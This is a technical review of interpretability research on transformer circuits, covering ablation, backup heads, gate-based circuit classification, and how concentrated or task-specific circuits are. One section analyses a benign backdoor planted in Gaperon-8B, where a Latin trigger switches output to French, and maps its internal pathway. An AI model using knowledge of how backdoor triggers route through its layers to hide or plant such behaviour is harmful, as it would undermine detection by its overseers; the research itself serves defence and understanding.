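Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent repair after an ablation comes from a later part that was already cancelling some of the ablated part's effect. Suppose that an early part adds 2 to the answer's logit, a later part reads this signal and subtracts half of it, and everything else adds 3. The total is 2 − 1 + 3 = 4. Without the early part, the later part has nothing to subtract and the total is 3. The loss is 1 instead of 2, which looks like repair, but no part held a spare copy or changed how it works.

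To distinguish a counterweight from a backup that switches on, Ahmad and colleagues varied the early signal in steps instead of deleting it. A strength λ of 1 is the signal on the normal prompt, and −1 is the signal on a matched prompt with the opposite answer. A backup that switches on should contribute a constant amount until the signal gets weak enough, and then more. A counterweight should follow a straight line,

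E(λ) = own + γλ

where E is the later part's contribution to the answer, "own" is the share that doesn't depend on the early signal, and the slope γ is negative. On a true-or-false task in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 of the 81 later parts they tested had a reliable slope. The slope was negative in 52 of them. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at two strengths in between fairly well. On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

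This evidence favours a gradual response over a switch, though a smooth curve could fit as well as a straight line, and most of the results come from one task. Gong and colleagues also saw the backups respond more strongly when more of the Name Mover Heads were removed. Their freezing test can't distinguish a gradual response from a switch, because it would show that changes in the backups produce the repair in both cases.

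### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Backup is one of several ways a component can depend on its inputs. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit as a combination of AND, OR and ADDER gates, each with a receiving component B and senders A1, A2 and so on. An AND gate needs all its senders, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate sums their contributions.

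They built an AND gate, an OR gate and an ADDER from a one-layer transformer with two heads. Each head outputs 1 when it is on, except in the ADDER, where one head outputs 1.5. If x is the sum of the two heads' outputs and ReLU(x) is the larger of x and 0, then the AND gate computes ReLU(x − 1), the OR gate computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), and the ADDER computes ReLU(x).

Their example of a larger circuit has four inputs:

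B1 = A1 AND A2, B2 = A3 OR A4, C = B1 + B2

In the table, C is the output, and "off" means that an input carries its corrupted value. The middle column shows noising, which starts from a normal run and switches inputs off. The last column shows denoising, which starts from a corrupted run and switches inputs on.

| Inputs changed | C after switching them off | C after switching them on |
|---|---|---|
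| None | 2 | 0 |
| A1 | 1 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | 0 |
| A3 | 2 | 1 |
| A4 | 2 | 1 |
| A1 and A2 | 1 | 1 |
| A3 and A4 | 1 | 1 |
| A1 and A3 | 1 | 1 |

Switching off A3 alone has no effect because A4 keeps the OR gate B2 active, so noising one input at a time misses both of B2's inputs. Switching on A1 alone has no effect because the AND gate B1 also needs A2, so denoising one input at a time misses both of B1's inputs.

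The same holds for any gate with two inputs. Write f(a1, a2) for its output, with 1 for an input that is on and 0 for one that is off. Noising the first input measures f(1,1) − f(0,1), and denoising it measures f(1,0) − f(0,0). The difference between the two results is the interaction:

I = f(1,1) − f(0,1) − f(1,0) + f(0,0)

| Gate | Effect of noising | Effect of denoising | Interaction I |
|---|---|---|---|
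| AND | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues therefore classify edges by searching for a circuit twice, once by noising and once by denoising. An edge that appears only in the noising circuit is an AND edge, one that appears only in the denoising circuit is an OR edge, and one that appears in both is an ADDER edge. In the example, the edges from A1 and A2 are AND edges, those from A3 and A4 are OR edges, and those from B1 and B2 to C are ADDER edges.

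Removing inputs in pairs gives the same information without a denoising run. Removing A1 and A2 together causes damage of 1, less than the sum of their separate effects, which is 2. Removing A3 and A4 together also causes damage of 1, but their separate effects sum to 0. For A1 and A3, which feed different gates, the joint damage equals the sum. Joint damage below the sum points to an AND gate, damage above the sum to an OR gate, and damage equal to the sum to an ADDER.

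### Why faithful circuits leave out backups

Most searches use noising, and Chen and colleagues worked out how each kind of search handles an OR gate. ACDC discards whichever input it tests first and keeps the other. Edge Pruning also keeps one input, because a second would make the circuit larger without making it more faithful. EAP scores each input with the other still present, so both scores are close to zero and it keeps neither.

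Keeping one of B2's two inputs is enough for faithfulness. Counting only the four inputs in the example, the smallest faithful circuit is A1, A2 and either A3 or A4. With A4, the circuit gives C = 2, the same as the full model, so its faithfulness is 1. But removing this circuit from the full model leaves A3, which still keeps B2 active, so C is 1 and the circuit's completeness is only 0.5.

The smallest complete circuit is A3, A4 and either A1 or A2. Removing A1, A3 and A4 leaves only A2, which can't activate B1 alone, so C falls to 0 and completeness is 1. Running only A1, A3 and A4 gives C = 1 and a faithfulness of 0.5. In general, a complete circuit needs every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate. A faithful circuit needs every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate, so a search that rewards faithfulness and small size will discard backups.

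Chen and colleagues' version of ACDC adds the damage in the noising run to the damage in the denoising run and removes an edge only if the total stays below the threshold. This keeps all three kinds of edge.

### Tests on GPT-2 small

They tried the combined search with ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning on IOI, Greater-Than and a grammar task (completing phrases such as "Many girls insulted" with "themselves"). They compared circuits with equal numbers of edges, from 100 to 5,000. Removing a circuit from the combined search hurt the model more than removing one from noising alone, and the gap was largest for EAP, the method that should miss OR gates completely. Circuits from denoising alone were less faithful than the combined circuits, but the noising circuits were about as faithful, so measuring only faithfulness would show little benefit from the combined search over noising. These results match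 the argument about gates.

If a search picks one OR input arbitrarily, repeated searches should return different circuits. Chen and colleagues ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. For IOI circuits with 1,000 edges found by ACDC, the average count was 21.8 edges higher with noising alone than with the combined search. It was 89.6 edges higher for Edge Pruning but only 4.7 higher for EAP, as expected, because EAP discards both inputs instead of picking one.

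They also tested the labels directly on IOI. For each gate, they removed one or two randomly chosen edges into the same receiving component and measured the increase in KL divergence, repeating this 30 times per component. Removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, but much more for ADDER gates. Removing one OR edge did very little damage. The OR result is weak evidence because the rule labels edges as OR partly because removing them alone does little damage. The AND and ADDER results are more informative, since the labels did not depend on removing edges in pairs.

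Chen and colleagues compared the gates that ACDC found with the known roles of the IOI heads. AND gates mostly joined heads with different roles. For instance, an Induction Head needed input from both a Duplicate Token Head and a Previous Token Head. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same role, such as several Induction Heads feeding one S-Inhibition Head. ADDER gates tended to combine early and late layers, often through MLP blocks, and contributed the most to the output. If this pattern is general, knowing the type of a gate would help to guess the roles of the components it joins, and vice versa.

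### What else changes the labels

The labels depend on where each search stops. If the noising circuit has 1,000 edges and the denoising circuit has 500, at least 500 edges appear only in the noising circuit, and the rule labels them AND regardless of their function. Chen and colleagues tested this by holding an IOI noising circuit at 100 edges and varying the denoising circuit from 60 to 140. Many ADDER edges were mislabeled as AND when the denoising circuit was too small and as OR when it was too large. The errors were acceptable when the two circuits were about the same size, so the researchers recommend equal sizes.

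Giving both circuits the same number of edges creates a different problem. The number of edges found only by noising must then equal the number found only by denoising, so the rule reports as many AND edges as OR edges for any model and task. Suppose a circuit really has 60 AND edges, 20 OR edges and 20 ADDER edges. A perfect noising search would find 80 edges and a perfect denoising search would find 40. Making the sizes equal means dropping real edges from one circuit or adding irrelevant ones to the other. Chen and colleagues match the sizes only roughly, so the proportions can vary somewhat, but their method doesn't show what the right sizes are.

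The proportions also depend as much on the search method as on the model. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, EAP found far fewer OR edges, and Edge Pruning found mostly ADDER edges. Chen and colleagues explain that Edge Pruning evaluates each edge separately, so when two AND edges share the credit for one gate, both may look too weak to keep.

With greedy searches such as ACDC, the rule mislabels edges even in the example circuit. A noising search that tests A3 before A4 returns A1, A2 and A4. A denoising search that tests A1 before A2 returns A2, A3 and A4. A2 and A4 appear in both results, so they count as ADDER edges under the rule, although A2 belongs to the AND gate and A4 to the OR gate. The rule mislabels one edge per gate, which is half the edges in a gate with two inputs but only a tenth in a gate with ten. The findings about roles come from ACDC, so they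 probably contain some of these errors.

The derivation also assumes that each gate feeds the output directly, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose instead that the output is (A1 AND A2) OR (A3 AND A4). When all four inputs are on, switching off A1 has no effect because A3 and A4 still work. When all four are off, switching on A1 has no effect because A2 is still off. Testing one input at a time would therefore miss all four, even though the output depends only on them.

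### Graded interactions

Real components are not simply on or off. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure the interaction I instead of using it as a label. For each head, f is the logit difference, a1 the state of the head, and a2 the state of everything that bypasses it. They proved that a head's noising effect equals its denoising effect plus I, which can take any value, positive or negative.

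In GPT-2 small, the values partly support the comparison to AND and OR gates. One Name Mover Head, head 9 in layer 9, behaved like an OR input, with a denoising effect of 2.58, a noising effect of only 0.29, and therefore an interaction of −2.28. Duplicate Token, Previous Token and Induction Heads behaved like AND inputs, with denoising effects near zero and positive interactions.

The two Negative Name Mover Heads also had positive interactions, but restoring them made the answer worse, with denoising effects of −0.8 and −1.6. None of the three gates has an input that works against the output. Whether a group of heads helps or hurts can also depend on what else is ablated. Ablating all the heads outside the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated.

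The interaction also depends on the corrupted prompt. The rankings of heads by noising and by denoising had a correlation of 0.51 when the corrupted prompt contained three different names, and 0.92 when it swapped the two names. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that the interaction is limited by how far the activations move between the original and corrupted prompts. When the prompts are very similar, almost every head looks like an ADDER input. A gate label therefore describes a component on a particular task and kind of corrupted prompt.

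### Removing parts in pairs

Comparing noising with denoising can show that a head depends on another part of the model, but it doesn't identify that part. Ablating heads in pairs can. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated each S-Inhibition Head together with each Duplicate Token, Previous Token and Induction Head, for a total of 36 pairs. For every pair, ablating both heads did less damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each one separately.

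The gate rule would classify all of these as AND pairs. But the S-Inhibition Heads read the other heads' output, so each pair is two consecutive links in a chain, and removing either one breaks it. Ablating pairs can't distinguish a chain from an AND gate, but the wiring can, because two inputs to an AND gate both feed the same receiver and one need not feed the other.

Four of the eight backup heads behave like the Name Mover Heads, and all four had negative interactions, as backups should. But three of the four had about the same effect with or without the Name Mover Heads, so they were not backing those heads up. Head 2 in layer 10 had an interaction of only −0.07, but its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the Name Mover Heads were removed. Another backup, head 2 in layer 11, went from hurting the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

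Denoising can miss such a backup because it restores the head's normal output, and a backup that is nearly inactive in normal use has little output to restore. In Chen and colleagues' OR gate, both inputs are always fully active. The gate scheme therefore covers backups that are always active, but not those that become active only after another part fails.

Testing every pair would find both, but the number of pairs grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and its 32,491 edges form about 528 million pairs. Gong and colleagues avoid most of this work by starting from a set S of parts that the researcher already knows about. For every other head u, they compute

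score(u) = damage from ablating u after removing S − damage from ablating u in the intact model

Here damage means the size of the change in the model's predictions, in either direction. A dormant backup gets a high score, while a head that is irrelevant or matters equally in both conditions gets a score near zero. With the three Name Mover Heads as S, a randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed from the intact model alone. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave only 40%, so the result depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage their removal does.

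The method seems less reliable elsewhere. Gong and colleagues compared its rankings with freezing tests on twelve sets of heads, covering IOI and repeated text. The rankings agreed with the measured repair in eleven of the twelve cases, but the average agreement was only 0.12, where 1 is perfect. The method also needs a good choice of S, so it can complete a partly known circuit but can't classify an unknown one.

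Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, tested all 1,024 combinations of ten IOI heads and gave each pair of heads two scores. For every combination of the other eight heads, they compared the improvement from including both heads with the sum of the improvements from including each one alone. Synergy is the largest amount by which the joint improvement exceeds that sum, and redundancy is the largest amount by which it falls short. A pair can score highly on both, because two heads may work jointly under one combination of the other heads and back each other up under another.

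The results fit poorly with the claim that OR gates join heads with the same role. Pairs of Name Mover Heads averaged 0.27 for synergy and 0.17 for redundancy, and pairs of S-Inhibition Heads averaged 0.20 and 0.04. Synergy was therefore higher than redundancy for both types, although Aghilar and colleagues describe same-role pairs as mostly redundant in one caption. The strongest redundancy, 0.23, was between a Duplicate Token Head and an Induction Head, a pair with no synergy. This suggests that the S-Inhibition Heads can use either source of the duplicate signal, though the evidence is only one pair of heads.

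The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Duplicate Token Heads and Induction Heads have different names because they work differently, but in this circuit both signal that a name has occurred before. If roles are defined by output rather than mechanism, the two share a role and fit Chen and colleagues' pattern. The high synergy among S-Inhibition Heads is harder to reconcile with that pattern. The two studies also measured different things, since Chen and colleagues labelled edges into a particular receiver and Aghilar's group scored heads by their effect on the final answer.

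The word "redundancy" causes further confusion. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) reports an experiment on AlphaMed-8B, a medical language model, in which ablating a set of attention heads and a set of MLP parts together did about 24% less damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each set alone. The paper calls this redundancy because the two effects overlap. By the gate rule, the same result points to an AND gate or a chain, in which both parts are necessary. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) also treats non-additive damage as a sign of redundancy, in a group of induction heads. Such claims can't be compared without knowing whether the joint damage was above or below the sum.

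### Removing whole paths

Chen, Yang and colleagues, who also proposed the gate scheme, argue in *Skill Path* (2026) that ablating one node or edge at a time ignores how connected parts depend on one another, which leads to two errors. In preemption, one cause acts first and keeps a second from acting, so removing the first seems to make no difference. In non-transitivity, A affects B and B affects C, but changing A leaves C as it was.

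Their alternative is to remove a whole path, meaning a chain of components from one layer to the next. This is difficult because many paths run through the same MLP block, and the block's output isn't the sum of what each path would produce alone. They therefore write

mlp(a + x) = mlp(a) + mlp(x) + compensation

where a is the output of the attention heads in a layer, x is the layer's input, and the compensation term is whatever makes the two sides equal. They then look for paths that appear in the circuits for texts that require a skill but disappear when they alter the texts to take the skill away. Removing the 466 paths for induction changed GPT-2 small's answer on almost all of 500 test samples. Removing 500 random paths did much less.

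This is good evidence that the chosen paths matter for induction, but the method can miss the dependence it was meant to capture. If the MLP block is an AND gate for a and x, then mlp(a) and mlp(x) are both 0 and the compensation term is 1. The term is −1 for an OR gate and 0 for an ADDER, so it matches the interaction I in all three cases. *Skill Path* leaves the compensation terms out of its paths, so an AND gate inside an MLP block would not belong to any of them.

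## How many parts carry a behaviour, and do they serve only that behaviour?

Ablating parts in pairs or along paths shows how they depend on one another, while ablating them in larger groups shows how widely a behaviour is spread across the model. A behaviour is concentrated if removing a few parts makes it fail, and distributed if it fails only when many are removed. A circuit is specific if removing it leaves other tasks mostly unharmed.

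### Counting the heads behind induction

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, measured concentration for induction in several open models. The test used 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. In each, a random token A appears once, followed by a random token B, and A appears again later after some filler. The model is right if its top prediction for the next token is B. The procedure has three steps:

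1. Score every attention head by its induction selectivity, which is the attention it pays from the second A to B, relative to an ordinary position.
2. Zero-ablate all the heads that score at least 100 times the ordinary level, and measure accuracy.
3. Lower the cutoff to 50, 30, 10 and 2, which adds more heads to the group each time, and measure accuracy again.

The result is an ablation-floor curve, which shows how much of the original accuracy remains as the group grows. The floor is the level at which removing more heads makes no further difference. (Xu's formula for selectivity divides by the attention that each position would get if the head spread it evenly. That would cap the score at about 255, but some reported scores run into the millions, so the divisor was probably the attention measured at other positions.)

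| Model | Heads in the model | Accuracy when intact | Heads ablated | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 1.00% | 2 | 0.05% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 256 | 4.80% | 4 | 0% |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 4.05% | 3 | 0.25% |
| | | | 6 | 0.05% |
| | | | 11 | 0% |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 3.7% | 8 | 0.10% |
| | | | 11 | 0% |

The models differ in how many heads must be ablated before accuracy stops falling. OLMo 1B's accuracy falls to 0.05% with two heads ablated, and lowering the cutoff as far as 10 doesn't reduce it further. OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its MLP weights on each token, falls to zero with four heads ablated, and the cutoffs of 50 and 30 select the same four. Pythia 1B keeps losing accuracy until eleven heads are ablated. Xu concludes that the models implement induction with a few highly specialised heads in one case and a looser group in another.

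The accuracies are too low to support much of that contrast. On 2,000 sequences, 1.00% is 20 correct answers and 0.05% is one, so the difference between six heads and eleven in Pythia 1B is a single sequence. If failure meant losing 90% of the original accuracy, OLMo 1B would need two heads and Pythia 1B three, as Pythia 1B's other heads affect only the last few correct answers.

As a control for each circuit, Xu also ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. This left accuracy at 4.40% in Pythia 1B and raised it to 2.20% in OLMo 1B, so the damage in those models came specifically from ablating the induction heads. In OLMoE, ablating random heads cut accuracy from 4.80% to 1.30%, almost three-quarters of the drop caused by ablating the circuit itself. The result also depends on which random heads are chosen. For the eleven-head group in Pythia 1B, one random set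 raised accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%, and eight other sets gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28.30%. Xu could not find a consistent cause. Something in those layers apparently suppresses the correct answer. Because ablating unrelated heads can change accuracy this much, the test is a poor basis for fine distinctions.

There is stronger evidence that a small group of heads matters. Ablating OLMoE's four heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as ablating random heads in the same layers, measured on ordinary web text at positions where the correct next token had appeared earlier.

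An incomplete search can make a circuit look more distributed or more resilient than it is, as happened with Pythia 410M. Xu first picked six heads by a measure of how varied their outputs were during training, and removing them eliminated only 43% of the model's induction accuracy. Removing a different set of three heads eliminated 77%. Xu then screened all 384 heads for induction selectivity and found eleven, and removing those eliminated all of the accuracy. Some of the eleven had been missed because they seemed to mainly do something else. One head mostly attends to the first token of the text, but ablating it alone halved induction accuracy.

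The ranking covers only heads that attend to B, but induction also needs previous-token heads. Removing eight or nine previous-token heads cut accuracy to zero in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and to 0.30% in OLMoE. So removing the two heads in OLMo 1B is enough to break induction, but those heads don't carry it by themselves. To break a chain like this, a researcher has to remove at most as many parts as there are in its smallest stage, even though many more parts may carry the behaviour.

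Xu also trained a small model six times, changing only the random seed, and tested whether it could recall a code word given earlier in a text. In one run, removing four heads in the first layer lowered accuracy from 84% to 15%. Removing them one at a time lowered it by 1, 4, 7 and 25 percentage points, a total of 37 points compared with 69 when all four were removed together, so these heads partly compensate for each other. In another run, removing the same four heads lowered accuracy from 53% to 25%, and removing four heads in the last two layers instead lowered it to 27%. The same design and training data had produced a circuit confined to one layer in the first run and a circuit spread over three layers in the second.

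The first of these circuits was also fairly specific to the recall task. Removing it raised the model's average error on ordinary text from 1.71 to 1.82. Removing four other heads from the same layer raised that error about as much, to 1.80, but had no effect on the recall task.

### One position, many heads

Parts other than heads can also be counted. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during training. Three Latin words (nine tokens) make the model switch from English to French. The paper measures the switch by LD, the average logit of a set of French tokens minus the average logit of a set of English tokens.

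They ran the model on a prompt ending in the trigger and replaced the residual stream at the last token position, in one layer at a time, with its value from a run with a corrupted trigger. They called the share of the effect that disappeared mitigation:

mitigation = ( LD_clean − LD_patched ) / ( LD_clean − LD_corrupt )

A score of 100% means changing one position has the same effect as corrupting the whole trigger. The score was at or near 100% in every layer, so the researchers describe the circuit as a serial bottleneck, meaning the pathway runs through a single position with no parallel route.

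The exact score depended on how the trigger was corrupted. Replacing the trigger's token embeddings with random noise gave mitigation above 100% in every layer, while replacing them with the embeddings of common English words such as "the" and "of" gave about 95%. A score above 100% means that the patched run ended up further from French than the fully corrupted run did. This is possible because activations from a noisy run can make French less likely for reasons unrelated to the trigger. In six of ten test cases, noise made the model produce repeated characters, fragments of code or other nonsense instead of normal English.

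The two percentages are also relative to different drops in LD. The median LD was about 5.5 with the trigger intact, −0.9 with noise and −2.4 with English words, so 100% mitigation is a drop of about 6.4 under noise and 7.9 with English words. In the last layers, mitigation under noise was about 108%, which corresponds to an LD of roughly 5.5 − 1.08 × 6.4 = −1.4. A mitigation of 95% with English words corresponds to roughly 5.5 − 0.95 × 7.9 = −2.0, so this intervention moved the output further from French despite its lower percentage.

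The bottleneck is partly a consequence of the architecture. A transformer reads its next-token prediction from the last position, so all the information used for the prediction has to be there by the final layer. In the first layers, the last position holds the ninth token of the trigger, so corrupting it breaks the trigger itself. The informative result is in the middle layers, where the other eight trigger tokens are still intact. Later heads could in principle read those tokens again, but they don't restore the effect.

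The same circuit is completely concentrated by position, but its early part is spread across many heads. Heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information about the trigger at the last position. None of them accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten most important together account for 20–25%. The MLP block in the final layer accounts for about 62%.

The backdoor's bottleneck is not specific to the backdoor, at least by position. The last position also carries everything else the model needs for its next word, and Kulumba and colleagues found that either kind of corruption there could produce nonsense. They did not measure this damage systematically. A defender could use the bottleneck to disable the backdoor, but doing so would also interfere with the model's ordinary output.

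### Testing circuits on other tasks

Most circuit papers test only one task, so they can't show whether a circuit is specific to that task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters (two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, and Qwen3-4B). The tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard halves of ARC, a set of school science questions.

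They built each task's circuit from the circuits of single prompts:

1. For each of 1,000 prompts, they scored every node by EAP-IG or by RelP, its variant with a modified backward pass, and kept the top 10%.
2. They defined the task circuit S as the nodes that appeared in at least a share P of these single-prompt circuits. In the main results, P is 50%.
3. They zero-ablated S and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts, both for the same task and for the other five.

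The full analysis was run twice, first with attention heads and MLP blocks as the nodes and then with single MLP neurons. Each model has 234 to 1,188 heads and MLP blocks in total, but 229,376 to 350,208 MLP neurons.

Consistency measures how much of each prompt's circuit C_i the task circuit covers:

reuse = average over prompts of |S ∩ C_i| / |C_i|

Necessity compares ablating S with ablating a random control set, which is meant to have the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks:

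necessity = ( accuracy without the control set − accuracy without S ) / accuracy of the intact model

The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average drop from ablating each of the other five circuits. A gap of zero means that ablating the task's own circuit lowers its accuracy no more than ablating another task's circuit does on average.

| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
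|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Specificity gap, mean ablation (points) | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

Circuits made of components are consistent from prompt to prompt but hardly specific to a task, while circuits made of neurons are task-specific but inconsistent across prompts. This contrast holds however strict P is, though the amounts change. At P = 85%, average reuse under EAP-IG was still 60.8% for components but practically zero for neurons.

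MLP blocks explain much of the result for components. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and its circuits contain about 24 components. Under EAP-IG, 93.5% of those components are MLP blocks (98.5% in the instruction-tuned version). The circuit for almost any task therefore includes most of the model's MLP blocks, which is why the circuits are so consistent and why those for logic and IOI can be identical. Removing that many blocks would probably ruin performance on any task.

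This also undermines the necessity scores for components. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuit for addition contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, so no control set can have the same mix of MLP blocks and heads. The comparison is then partly between removing MLP blocks and removing heads. The specificity gap avoids this problem because it doesn't use the control.

Li and Subramani also split each pair of circuits into a shared core and the components found in only one of the two, this time at P = 100%. Ablating the shared core did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and only 25% on the other tasks. So whole heads and MLP blocks can be specific to a task, although the ablations showed this for only one of the six tasks.

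IOI is the exception for neurons, since ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy on IOI unchanged. A follow-up with learned features in Gemma 2 2B suggests why. Removing the 256 features shared by most IOI prompts did not reduce accuracy, but removing each prompt's own top features made the correct name at least 100,000 times less likely. The shared features probably encode the sentence template, while the features that determine the name differ from prompt to prompt. A rule that keeps only recurring nodes can therefore discard the ones that determine the answer.

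Apart from that, features behaved much like neurons. The average specificity gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Average reuse was higher for features, at 17.3% compared with 9.4% for neurons, mostly because of addition.

Specificity also varies by task in other work with features. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025), removing the groups of features for facts about countries mostly left accuracy on other tasks at or near 100%. Removing the groups for changing the form of a verb lowered accuracy on all tasks, in some cases to 62–73%.

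The search method affects overlap more than the task does. On a scale where 0 means no shared nodes and 1 means identical circuits, the EAP-IG and RelP component circuits for the same task scored 0.23 on average, whereas the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks scored 0.56. Both methods still found the same contrast between components and neurons. None of the tasks required a long answer or several steps, so circuits for harder tasks might behave differently.

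### Parts that related tasks share

Earlier studies treated overlap between circuits as a finding about the model's algorithms. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared IOI with the Colored Objects task in GPT-2 Medium, which is larger than GPT-2 small. A typical Colored Objects prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ends with a question about the pencil's colour.

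The IOI and Colored Objects circuits share 25 of their 32 distinct heads, or 78%. Two random sets of the same sizes, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would share about two. Both circuits detect a repeated word and use it to determine what to copy. The Colored Objects circuit has three "content gatherer" heads in place of the IOI circuit's three inhibition heads and one negative mover head. The content gatherer heads send the mover heads information about which object the question is about.

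Li and Subramani object that high overlap might only mean that every task needs these heads. Merullo and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence against this. First, the published circuit for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit, so overlap is not automatic. Second, they intervened on GPT-2 Medium, which gets only 49.6% of Colored Objects prompts right. This seems to be partly because its inhibition heads are active but spread their signal over all the colours. When the researchers adjusted four heads so that this part of the circuit behaved more as it does in IOI, accuracy rose to 93.7% and the later heads responded as expected from the IOI circuit.

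That experiment is much stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the 78%. That figure also leaves out MLP blocks, which ran as normal throughout. Li and Subramani include MLP blocks, and the circuits they find overlap even for unrelated tasks such as addition and science questions. The two studies are compatible, because particular heads can form a reusable mechanism for choosing among options while the MLP blocks do work that nearly every task needs.

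In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on ten deliberately related operations on strings of symbols, such as copying a string, reversing it, repeating it, or swapping its first and last symbols. They then used learned masks to find a circuit of neurons for each operation.

Most pairs of circuits shared between 20% and 30% of the neurons found in either one. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting shared 36–42%. Some overlap would occur by chance, and the amount depends on the size of the circuits. If two circuits contain fractions p and q of the neurons, chosen at random, the expected overlap is about

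pq / ( p + q − pq )

The circuits for copying and repeating contain about 13% and 20% of the neurons, and two random circuits of those sizes would overlap by 9%. The largest circuit contains 39%, and two random circuits of that size would overlap by 24%. An overlap of 25% is therefore well above chance for small circuits but close to chance for large ones. The true chance levels are probably higher, because some parts of the model are far more active than others in these tasks.

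Circuits that share neurons also can't necessarily do each other's tasks. Mondorf and colleagues ran each circuit on the other operations and scored its predictions against the full model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlap the most, yet they scored lower on one another's tasks than many pairs that overlap less. The copy circuit scored 0.64 on the swap task, but swapping changes only the first and last symbols, so copying gets most of the string right anyway. On the symbols that differ between the two tasks, it scored 0.01.

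Combining circuits sometimes produced a new ability. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could perform "echo", which repeats the last symbol of a string, but a circuit with the neurons of both got 78% of echo tasks right. Combining circuits also often reduced accuracy on a task that one of them could already do. Adding the neurons of the reverse circuit to the swap circuit gave 45% accuracy on reversing, compared with 96% for the reverse circuit alone. Such a large drop suggests that the circuits are not self-contained modules.

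These circuits also depended on the kind of ablation. Mean and zero ablation gave circuits of similar size, but these often contained different neurons, especially for operations on a single string, and the zero-ablation circuits were less faithful. Random variation in the search can't explain the difference, because searches with different random seeds converged on the same circuit. Mean ablation may also make a circuit look more specific than its neurons are. When the researchers test the copy circuit on swapping, the neurons outside it keep their average values from copying prompts, and those averages may themselves encode the instruction to copy.

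### Two classes, or two ends of a scale?

The evidence fits a continuous scale better than two classes. The ablation-floor curves show no natural dividing line between concentrated and distributed behaviours, and the models' ranking can change depending on how much accuracy loss counts as failure. Backup parts make the classes even harder to separate, because a behaviour that has them takes more removals to break even if only a few parts are normally active.

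A circuit's position on the scale also depends on the choice of nodes. In Li and Subramani's work on Gemma 2 2B, the average task circuit contained about 24 components (about 10% of the model's total), 2,242 neurons (about 0.9%) or 226 features (about 0.05% of those available). The feature circuits had a tenth as many nodes as the neuron circuits but were about as necessary and as specific. The larger count for neurons may only mean that one feature summarises the activity of many neurons, so it doesn't show that the behaviour is more distributed.

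Two classes could still exist if most behaviours need either very few parts or very many. Testing this would require ablation curves for many behaviours in one model, with the same nodes and failure threshold for each behaviour and several random controls. Xu's curves cover one behaviour in several models. Li and Subramani cover six tasks, but they fix the size of each prompt's circuit in advance, so those sizes can't show how many parts each task needs.

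## Which groups of components appear in a model's wiring and activity?

In ablation studies, researchers start from a behaviour and look for the components that produce it. They can also graph the whole model before choosing a task and look for communities, which are groups of nodes more strongly connected to one another than to the rest. The edges can be based on the weights, which determine how well each component can read what another writes, or on which components are active on the same tokens. Each community is a candidate circuit, possibly for a behaviour that nobody has thought to test.

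### Edges from the weights

*The Communication Map of a Transformer*, from August 2026, extends Elhage and colleagues' composition score from pairs of heads to every kind of component. If a component writes to the residual stream through the matrix W and a later one reads from it through the matrix R, their coupling coefficient is

C = ‖RW‖ / ( ‖R‖ · ‖W‖ )

where the double bars again denote the Frobenius norm. For two heads, W is the earlier head's W_OV, and R depends on the channel.

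| Channel | R, from the later head | What the earlier head can change |
|---|---|---|
| K-composition | W_QK | What the later head finds at each position it could attend to |
| Q-composition | W_QK, transposed | What the later head looks for |
| V-composition | W_OV | What the later head copies |

Splitting each matrix into perpendicular directions shows what C measures:

C² = Σ over k, l of p_k · q_l · cos²θ_kl

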